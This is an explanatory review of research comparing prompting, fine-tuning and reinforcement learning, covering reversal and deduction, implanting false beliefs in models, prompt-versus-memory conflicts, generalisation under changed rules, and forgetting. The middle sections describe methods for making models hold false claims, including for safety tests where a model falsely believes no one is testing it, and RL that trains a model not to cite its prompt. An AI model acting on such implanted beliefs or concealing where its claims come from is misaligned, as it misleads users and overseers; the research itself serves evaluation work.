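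One test used 3,600 short examples about invented celebrities, taken from the study by Berglund and colleagues that named the reversal curse. Some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For these celebrities, the test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four. With the examples in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Besides failing to infer the reverse, it had learned to prefer names that came after a description in training, whatever the question.

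Prompting had a smaller advantage on 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The nonsense words may be part of the reason, since prompting also became much less accurate when made-up words replaced the celebrities' names.

To test deduction, Lampinen and colleagues used 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model then rated six possible statements about troff and yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and prompting did much better than fine-tuning. Word association may explain the fine-tuned model's partial success, because training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could make "All X include Z" more likely without any logical inference. The same association gives wrong answers when "all" becomes "some".

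The most realistic test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with nonsense names. Here prompting was only moderately better than fine-tuning, and fine-tuning by itself beat chance on reversals. The other facts in the articles may have helped the model infer the reversals indirectly. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may fail to reverse it, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can still associate eagles with birds. Both methods struggled when the articles gave only one fact about a category, the name of the larger category it belonged to.

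However, in a smaller, 8-billion-weight version of the model, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including the deductions. In a preliminary experiment on an invented procedure for transforming formulas, prompting did better with few examples, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew.

Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the fine-tuning data. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and also list what followed from each document when it had the whole set in its prompt. A model fine-tuned on the original documents plus these inferences was almost always right about the celebrities, and it beat prompting on many of the other tests. This result fits the work of Coda-Forno and colleagues, since the model has to predict A when the sentence is reversed.

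The laboratory could do the same by generating sentences such as "For a repeat potassium test, fill in form K-17" and "The fourth-floor clinic's samples are exempt". As with other synthetic text, someone would have to check these sentences for errors.

### New strings from an invented grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They compared fine-tuning and in-context learning in 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, using invented languages instead of facts. Each language has a grammar that produces strings of symbols, such as digits. The model receives some of these strings without any instructions, either as training data or as a list in its prompt.

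Ghosh and colleagues tested models on new valid strings and on invalid strings that differed from valid ones by a single edit. Their score is the chance that a model gives a random valid string a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5. With enough training strings, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. Prompting with up to 32 strings, the most that every model could fit, gave averages between 0.59 and 0.78 for different model families. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, although prompting came close in three models of about 7 billion weights.

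The researchers next changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the resulting languages. Fine-tuning and prompting now performed about equally, and both did well only when a single rule had changed.

This doesn't contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because the two studies test different things. New strings from the same grammar are like new potassium cases under the same rule, and a developer can easily generate hundreds of those for training. A reversed fact follows from the original fact, but strings from a changed grammar don't follow from the original strings. Neither method had much information for predicting them, so the tie is weak evidence about reversals or deductions. The tie also didn't hold for ordinary language. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning carried over better to unfamiliar data on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another.

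Across the studies, prompting worked less well with unfamiliar symbols. In the invented languages, it did worst with tokens that were rare in the models' pretraining data. A manual full of internal codes could cause the same problem. On this evidence, fine-tuning is a good choice for applying one rule to thousands of routine cases, and a prompt is better for questions that combine several pages, unless the training data already includes those combinations.

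### Belief depth

All these facts were invented, so the models had no earlier knowledge to contradict them. But a model may have read textbooks that give different potassium limits from the laboratory's. It might repeat the laboratory's figure of 6.1 when asked and still reason as if the textbooks were right.

Belief depth is the degree to which a model treats an added claim like something it learned in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and how it represents the claim internally. One of their false claims is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used the claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. To challenge the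 claim, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. To study the model's internal representation, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true.

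Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods of doing so, including prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (text that comes before the user's first message) for each claim, and the researchers used the best one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which, like ROME, directly rewrites the association between a subject and an object in the weights.

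The remaining method was synthetic document fine-tuning. Given several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, a model generates 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. The developer then continues pretraining the target model on these documents, in this case using LoRA and adding an equal number of ordinary web pages to make the target model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. The documents average about 500 tokens, so each claim takes about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate.

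Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the claims in related tasks. The prompted model often abandoned the claims when challenged, while the model trained on synthetic documents usually kept them. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It requires each claim to be split into short statements, each about one subject and one object, and the model often failed to connect these into a coherent account.

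The ordinary probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the model had been given the claim through prompting or synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller Llama model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true statements, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to pick out the false statements, testing each probe on topics left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones the model had learned from synthetic documents.

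For synthetic document fine-tuning, the results by class of claim were:

| Class of claim | Example | Under challenge | Escaped the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly held | All |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Mostly held | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | None |
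| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | None |

### Why prompted claims collapse and some trained claims fail

Prompting doesn't change the weights, which probably explains both why it works and why it fails. When the model writes code for an oven, attention can retrieve 450°F from the prompt, and the task gives the model no reason to question it. But 350°F is still in the weights. A request to answer from first principles makes that knowledge relevant, and an opponent's arguments add more text that competes with the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told the model to pretend that a claim was true. The model did well on open questions but poorly when they also asked it to examine its own reasoning.

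Training on synthetic documents changes what a model says about a claim even when its context doesn't mention the claim, and it also gives the model supporting details. In debates, the trained models cited these details and tried to persuade their opponents. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not make a trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, consistently less likely to accept the false claims, and the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

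The false inverse cube law of gravity is harder to implant, presumably because so much else in the weights contradicts it. Pretraining covers the inverse square law and also the orbits, tides and physics exercises that depend on it, and 40,000 documents cannot revise all of them. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim explained about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted it. Adding more distinct documents helped mainly with the least plausible claims. Varying the documents mattered most when the model had to use a claim in related tasks, and made little difference to its answers to direct questions.

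Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The original model could recognise such documents as false if asked, but training on them still implanted all but the least plausible claims about as well as training without the notice. A laboratory that trains a model on old editions of its manual therefore can't rely on the word "superseded" at the top of a page to stop the model from learning the old threshold.

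### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any claim that a developer puts in a labelled field of its system prompt. They wanted a cheaper way to run safety tests in which a model has a false belief, for example that no one is testing it.

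Each of their main training examples had a claim in the field, followed by a document that treated the claim as true, and they computed the loss only on the document. They added ordinary questions where the field was empty or held an irrelevant claim, to teach the model when to ignore the field. Then they tested the model on false claims that were not in the training data. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the field or the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning.

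On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the increase came from the first 100 claims, and each further tenfold increase in claims added about 0.1. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably helped. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000.

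The trained model did nearly as well on estimates and questions about consequences as models that were each fine-tuned on synthetic documents about a single claim, but it abandoned claims more often when users pushed back. In one test, a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The original model still asserted the claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, the trained model did so in 47%, and the single-claim models did so more often than that.

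The trained model also still cited its prompt more often than the researchers wanted, so they added a round of RL with GRPO. A response received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the share of claims the model maintained after push-back to 55%, and on some tests it brought the belief rate level with that of ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

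But the reward is almost identical to the belief rate, so Sutradhar and Roger warn that RL may have taught the model to stop mentioning the field without increasing its belief in the claims. A high score can mean little, since in one of their failed runs the belief rate reached 1.0 while the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims after training on documents without the RL stage, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

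To measure something RL had not directly trained, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after a false claim in the field, the count averaged 0.53 in the original model and 0.01 in the trained one, about the same as after a true claim.

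### What the measures of belief leave open

The low count after training could mean that the model accepts the claim, or that training has weakened its reaction to falsehood in general. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, outside the field, the count was 1.74 in the original model and about 0.3 in the trained ones. The lens still seems to detect something relevant, because when challenged, the model with RL was less likely to maintain claims that had a higher count (a correlation of −0.37). There was no such relationship without the RL stage.

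The stricter probes of Slocum and colleagues can detect a difference that has nothing to do with whether the model disbelieves a statement. One relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and it may have detected that the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

None of this settles whether a model has beliefs in the way that people do. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. A laboratory needs to know how the model behaves, but these tests don't always reward the behaviour it needs. The belief rate would count "The manual sets the limit at 6.1" as a failure, although a technician can check that answer more easily than one without a source. Resistance to challenge is useful only while the claim is true, because a model that keeps giving 6.1 when corrected becomes a hazard if the laboratory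 raises its threshold to 6.3.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Models can abandon even knowledge from ordinary pretraining when the prompt contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and put a false answer in the prompt. When the false statement came directly before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer and then received the false statement from a "new source", they still followed it 85.1% and 84.0% of the time, respectively.

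Well-known facts were harder to override. In this second condition, Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer on 84.6% of obscure subjects but only 53.8% of popular ones. If believing a fact meant keeping to it when challenged, these models would hardly believe many of the true facts they can recite.

A simpler explanation is that the models took the question to be about the statement they had just received. Jeripity Venkata found that models almost always agreed with a document when told to answer only from it, but agreed between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

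In smaller models, seemingly minor changes have large effects. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models, the largest with 32 billion weights, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because the smallest ones did not know some of the facts. Instruction tuning and other later training had no consistent effect. It raised the share of remembered answers by 21 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct series and lowered it by 13 in the Qwen3 series.

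The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one older model's agreement with the statement from 29% to 93%, but it made several newer models agree less. In the most consistent result, all 31 models followed a false claim more often when it came in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens than when it came in a single sentence.

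Researchers do not yet know how a model chooses between the prompt and its memory. Several studies have found directions in the activations that can push it toward one or the other. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that these findings do not show whether the model uses those directions when no one intervenes.

A laboratory whose limit differs from the textbooks' can make the model more likely to use the laboratory's figure by giving it the full passage from the manual and telling it to answer from that passage. The laboratory can also test the prompt on questions in its technicians' own words, including some that quote the textbook figure.

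## Whether fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

If the laboratory raises its potassium limit from 6.1 to 6.3, it can put the new figure in the prompt, but a model trained on thousands of cases under the old limit may go on applying 6.1. Experiments suggest that the training data affect how well a model adapts to new rules at least as much as the choice between SFT and RL does. These experiments came after the popular slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises, which implies that a laboratory should choose RL if it expects its rules to change.

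### A card game and a street map

The claim that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which studied reasoning tasks with changed rules or images. They found that RL, especially with a reward for the final outcome, improved performance on task variants absent from training, whereas SFT "tends to memorize the training data" and struggles with them. By memorising they mean producing near-exact copies of training examples, but their main experiments measure accuracy on the variants rather than copying.

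In one task, the model has to write an equation that makes 24 from the values of four playing cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. For example, a king with a 2, a 4 and an 8 makes 24 as 10 + 2 + 4 + 8 under the old rule, but as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 under the new one. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets and chooses a move at each point. It learned to turn by compass direction, such as "northeast", and then had to use relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

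Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT so that it would answer in the right format. From there they continued with either more SFT on expert answers or RL, using the same amount of computation. Under the changed rules, the percentages of correct answers (or, for navigation, of correct moves) were:

| Test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
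| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

These results are stronger evidence that SFT memorises than that RL generalises. SFT made performance much worse, especially in navigation, but RL's gains were modest, and the RL-trained model still failed about 85% of the card games with new values. RL did much better when the images changed and the rules stayed the same. Training on New York streets with RL raised the success rate on routes in nine cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

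In the card game, a checking program told the model when an answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. Both models could retry in the test, but only the RL-trained model had done so in training. With only one attempt per problem, RL's gain on the new card values shrank to about half a point, compared with six points for ten attempts.

RL also depended on the earlier SFT. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed, because the original model rambled and the program could not find an answer to reward. But RL could not teach the model to use the new directions when SFT had already overtrained it on compass directions.

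Chu and colleagues tested whether better data would help SFT generalise. They trained a model on card-game examples that included mistakes and the checking program's messages, but accuracy under the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT and not from its data. However, all of these examples counted face cards as 10, so the added variety did not extend to the rule.

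### Training on one rule or on many

If the sentence that gives the card values is the same in every training example, a model can ignore it without making more errors. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this explains the failure. They put new card values in the prompt but scored the answers using the old values. A model that was ignoring the new values would do well on this test, while one that had lost the ability to play would do badly.

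They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 of Chu's examples, then tried two changes to the data. One was to vary the rule, so that face cards counted as 8 in some examples and 9 in others, for instance, with the prompt always giving the values. The other was to include written reasoning before each answer. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | Old values | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | New values in prompt, marked by old ones |
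|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| SFT, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 0 |
| SFT, both changes | 97 | 93 | 89 | 0 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 0 |

The first row shows a model that still plays well but does not apply the new rule. Varying the rule during training fixed this, but the model still failed when face cards were worth more than 10, which required calculating with numbers that were not in its training. Training with written reasoning solved both problems in this game, but it was not enough in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which Lin and colleagues changed the names of the four moves. There, the same Llama model solved 21–43% of puzzles after training with reasoning alone, and at least 95% after training with both reasoning and variation.

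The comparison with RL is less conclusive. RL might also have done better with varied rules, but Lin and colleagues did not report such a run. They chose the best version of each model by its average score on the same tests. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained on each game with RL, so the SFT models were partly learning from RL's results. Even so, SFT can go from complete failure to about 90% success under a changed rule with no change to its objective.

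### From mathematics to other subjects

A model can also generalise by applying what it learned in one subject to others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL. For SFT, they used solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B that had correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers.

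Both methods raised the average mathematics score, from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and 53.8% with RL. They also raised the average on other reasoning tasks, such as coding, science and planning, from 30.2% to 45.3% with SFT and 51.0% with RL. (The paper reports 60.0% for RL, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.) The methods differed most on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The average on these fell from 45.7% to 21.1% after SFT but rose to 53.2% after RL. Among more than 20 published models, those trained with RL also transferred better, though the models differed in their data too.

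Some of SFT's losses may be due more to the form of the answers than to ability. On HaluEval, where a model must say whether a text contains made-up information, the SFT model scored 2.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably failing to give a plain yes or no.

The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, again with solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, mathematics improved a lot while other tasks improved little or got worse, much as Huan and colleagues had found. When they continued to eight passes, scores on many tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above the original model's. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%, and HaluEval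 from 54.7% to 72.8%.

The model's answers became much longer during the dip and shorter again during the recovery. Ren and colleagues think that a model first imitates the length of the solutions and only later learns to use the methods in them, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. Their other experiments fit this explanation:

- Short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered coding to 20.4% and science to 38.4%, both below the original model.
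- Long solutions to a toy arithmetic game, which contain almost no subject knowledge, raised coding to 43.8% and science to 53.0%.
- The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion weights, improved little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of weight updates. SFT did better on all five tests of mathematics, coding, science and general reasoning, and the results on other tasks were mixed. This shows that RL's advantage in the experiment by Huan and colleagues was not inevitable, but not that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to how the reward is designed. The extra SFT also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

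### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

A model usually trains on far more answers in RL than in SFT. GRPO with eight rollouts per problem gives it eight answers to each problem, while SFT typically gives it one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference step by step. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of general questions on subjects such as science, health care and planning. The SFT answers came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself, or from a mixture of the two.

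| Training | Number of SFT answers | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, answers by Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, answers by the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, answers by Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, answers by the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

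In experiments by Hou and colleagues, SFT with one correct answer per problem fell well short of RL. SFT came close to RL when it used 39,623 correct answers, as many as RL had found. It performed as well as RL when they added 98,641 wrong answers to match the total number of rollouts.

They say that the best mixture generalises better than RL, but it is safer to treat the two as tied. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about the size of the standard error of the difference. That error covers only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, because they trained each model once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

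Answer format could explain much of the original gap. With one answer per problem, nearly three-quarters of RL's lead came from two related exams, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%, but the model trained on 15,607 answers written by Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. It must often have failed to give its choice in a form the test program could read.

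Hou and colleagues suggest that more answers also help by exposing the model to rare solution methods. They used a model to label the methods in each solution, such as parity arguments or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often on the general tests. When the researchers removed solutions with rare methods from the training data, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that used such methods fell from 108 to 40. This shows that rare methods in the training data affect how the model solves new problems, but not that they account for most of the improvement.

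RL may also train on better-chosen problems, since GRPO in effect skips those that are too easy or too hard for the model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that work with images, proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap with RL. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that SFT did better on the general tests when they used only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL, rather than the full set.

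The results of Hou and colleagues and Ren and colleagues seem to conflict on whether repeating a smaller set of training data helps. Hou and colleagues found that three passes over the 39,623 correct answers did worse than one pass over the full 138,264. Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over 2,560 problems did better than one pass over 20,480, with the same number of updates. The source of the answers may explain the difference. A stronger model's long solutions are hard to imitate and need repetition, while answers from an RL-trained copy of the same model are already close to what the model being trained would write. If so, SFT could probably learn more from Qwen3-14B than Hou and colleagues' single pass showed.

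### Features that RL strengthens

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for differences between SFT and RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B by SFT and by RL on the same data, and RL again transferred better. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% before training, 51.8% after SFT and 89.5% after RL.

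To compare the models' activations, they used a sparse crosscoder. This is a small network that converts the activations of two or more models into one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs each model's activations from that list. Each feature k has one set of weights for rebuilding the original model's activations, W_O,k, and another for the trained model's, W_T,k. Its share,

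‖W_T,k‖ / (‖W_O,k‖ + ‖W_T,k‖),

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, is 0.5 if both models use the feature equally and close to 1 if only the trained model uses it.

Most features had a share near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then changed little. RL changed the features less but kept changing them throughout training, and it left most of the original model's features in place.

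Shi and colleagues then collected questions that the RL-trained model got right and the original got wrong. They picked out the features that were more active in the RL-trained model on these questions, and kept only those that appeared in every task. Disabling these features made the RL-trained model significantly worse, and amplifying them in the original model made it better, even on tasks they had not used to find the features.

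These interventions show that the features help to cause the better performance. The second one also suggests that the original model already had much of what it needed, which fits the view that RL mostly strengthens existing abilities. But the interventions don't show that the RL objective itself strengthens the features. The RL-trained model learned from its own answers and the SFT model from answers it was given, so the source of the answers could explain the contrast. Applying the same method to SFT models trained on an RL-trained model's answers, like those Hou and colleagues made, would help to settle this.

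### Four differences behind the slogan

In most of these experiments, SFT and RL differ in who wrote the answers, how many answers there are, whether training penalises wrong ones, and the training objective.

The choice of model to write the training answers had the largest measured effect. Qwen2.5-7B scored seven points higher after fine-tuning on 138,264 answers from its own RL-trained version than after fine-tuning on the same number from Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-8B-Base the difference was 2.4 points. This finding is of limited practical use, because a developer who has the RL-trained model could use it directly.

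The number of answers mattered almost as much. Raising it from one to eight per problem added five points when the RL-trained model wrote the answers, but less than two when Qwen3-14B did.

GRPO makes wrong answers less likely, whereas Hou and colleagues used them as SFT targets, which makes them more likely. Surprisingly, this training helped, perhaps because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps. Penalising wrong answers therefore can't be essential for this kind of transfer. It may matter more for short factual answers, which have no useful steps to learn from. In the closed-book recall experiments by Yang, Zang and colleagues, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers did worse than GRPO. SFT can also penalise wrong answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions that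 do, including one that gives every correct solution the same positive reward and every incorrect one the same negative reward.

No experiment here has isolated the effect of the training objective. The closest is the final comparison by Hou and colleagues, in which SFT and RL used about the same number of answers from about the same source. The two methods tied, although they treated wrong answers in opposite ways. The match was imperfect because RL learned from the answers of a model that was still training, while SFT learned from those of the finished model. Any effect of the objective itself on transfer between reasoning tasks is probably small compared with the effects of the data.

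### A domain whose rules may change

In all the changed-rule tests, the new rule was in the prompt. Neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning can train a model on a change made after training ends, so a laboratory that expects to revise its potassium limit should include the limit in the prompt during both training and use.

It should also vary the limit in the training data. A short program can generate cases with limits of 5.6, 6.4 or 7.0 and different time limits, and work out the right answer to each. The limits should cover the whole range the laboratory might adopt, since the card-game model trained on varied rules without reasoning did badly with larger numbers. Each target answer should include the reasoning, starting with the limit given in the prompt.

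The same applies to RL. If the scoring code always uses 6.1, a model that ignores the prompt and applies 6.1 earns full reward. After RL on Sokoban with fixed names for the moves, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 90% of the time with the original names but only 55–76% with new ones. For a rule as simple as this one, where a program can write the answers, SFT on varied cases takes fewer resources than RL.

Before relying on either model, the laboratory can use Lin and colleagues' test. If the prompt sets the limit at 6.3, a result of 6.2 from a five-hour-old sample can be reported, but under the limit used in training it would need a repeat. If the model outputs "repeat" in cases like this, it is still applying the rule from its training.

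## What domain training does to the model's other abilities

A laboratory that trains a model on potassium cases probably also wants it to keep writing clear letters, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Training on something new can cause a model to lose such earlier abilities, because old and new abilities share the same weights. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Forgetting can also make answers within the domain worse. For example, a model that has become worse at following instructions may use capitals when a user wants a mathematics problem solved in lowercase letters only.

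Prompting avoids this because the weights don't change. A long prompt can still disturb unrelated answers, as Liu's blank padding did, but only while it is in the context.

### New and old tasks in *RL's Razor*

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting after SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Stronger models wrote the SFT answers in mathematics and chemistry. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, following instructions, working out what a pronoun refers to, and coding.

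A higher learning rate usually makes a model learn more of the new task and forget more of the old ones, so comparing one run of each method could be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method, varying the learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per update) and other settings. They plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on the old ones and drew a curve through the best combinations. Along this frontier, models that score higher on the new task score lower on the old ones.

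As the model's score on the new task rose, its scores on earlier tasks stayed nearly level with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when SFT was used for mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, SFT lowered the earlier scores only a little at first, but much more as the model approached its highest scores on the new task. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started with better general scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

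### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To look for the cause of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete training runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models. They instead used a small network that had learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone. During this training, any label counted as correct if it was odd or even to match the digit. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing pictures.

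The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence KL(original ‖ trained), measured on the new task. A single curve based on it fitted both SFT and RL and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34–58%, depending on the measure, and the change in activations for 52–55%. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. If the relationship holds, a laboratory can get an early warning of forgetting by measuring KL divergence on its potassium questions, without testing every other ability.

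Two models can be right equally often and still be at different distances from the original. Suppose the right decision for an old sample is to repeat the test, which the model can say in two ways:

| Answer | Original model | Trained model A | Trained model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat the test" | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.01 |
| "Run it again" | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.89 |
| "Report it" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

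Both trained models are right 90% of the time. For model A, the divergence is

0.30 log(0.30/0.675) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.225) + 0.60 log(0.60/0.10) = 0.75.

For model B it is 1.88, because B almost never uses the wording that the original model used most often. SFT on the answers of a biochemist who always writes "Run it again" moves the model toward B. RL rewards both wordings equally, and the model samples "Repeat the test" three times as often as "Run it again", so RL tends to preserve that difference.

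Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this. If a developer samples answers from a model and discards the wrong ones, the rest follow the distribution q that has the smallest KL(q ‖ original) of all distributions that are always right. In the example, q gives the two right wordings probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and has a KL of 0.92, while always answering "Run it again" has a KL of 2.30. RL with a right-or-wrong reward repeatedly moves the model toward its own filtered answers, and under idealised conditions it ends at the closest policy that is always right. Real networks don't fully meet those conditions. The proof also uses KL in the opposite direction from the best predictor, though in the toy task that direction predicted almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

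### SFT on the closest correct answers

If forgetting depends on how far the model moves from the original rather than on the training method, SFT should cause little forgetting when its target answers are close to what the model would already say. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this directly on the toy task. For each digit, they calculated which always-correct distribution of labels was closest to the original network's own, and drew the SFT labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than RL did. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL.

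No one knows how to calculate the closest set of correct answers for a language model, so the oracle test has been run only on the toy network. Evidence from language models is less clear. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT and moves the model less. But across the paper's models and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. For a small Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on the model's own correct answers gave a divergence of 39 and an average loss of 34.6 points on other tasks. SFT on a larger model's answers gave a greater divergence, 48, but a smaller loss, 28.9 points.

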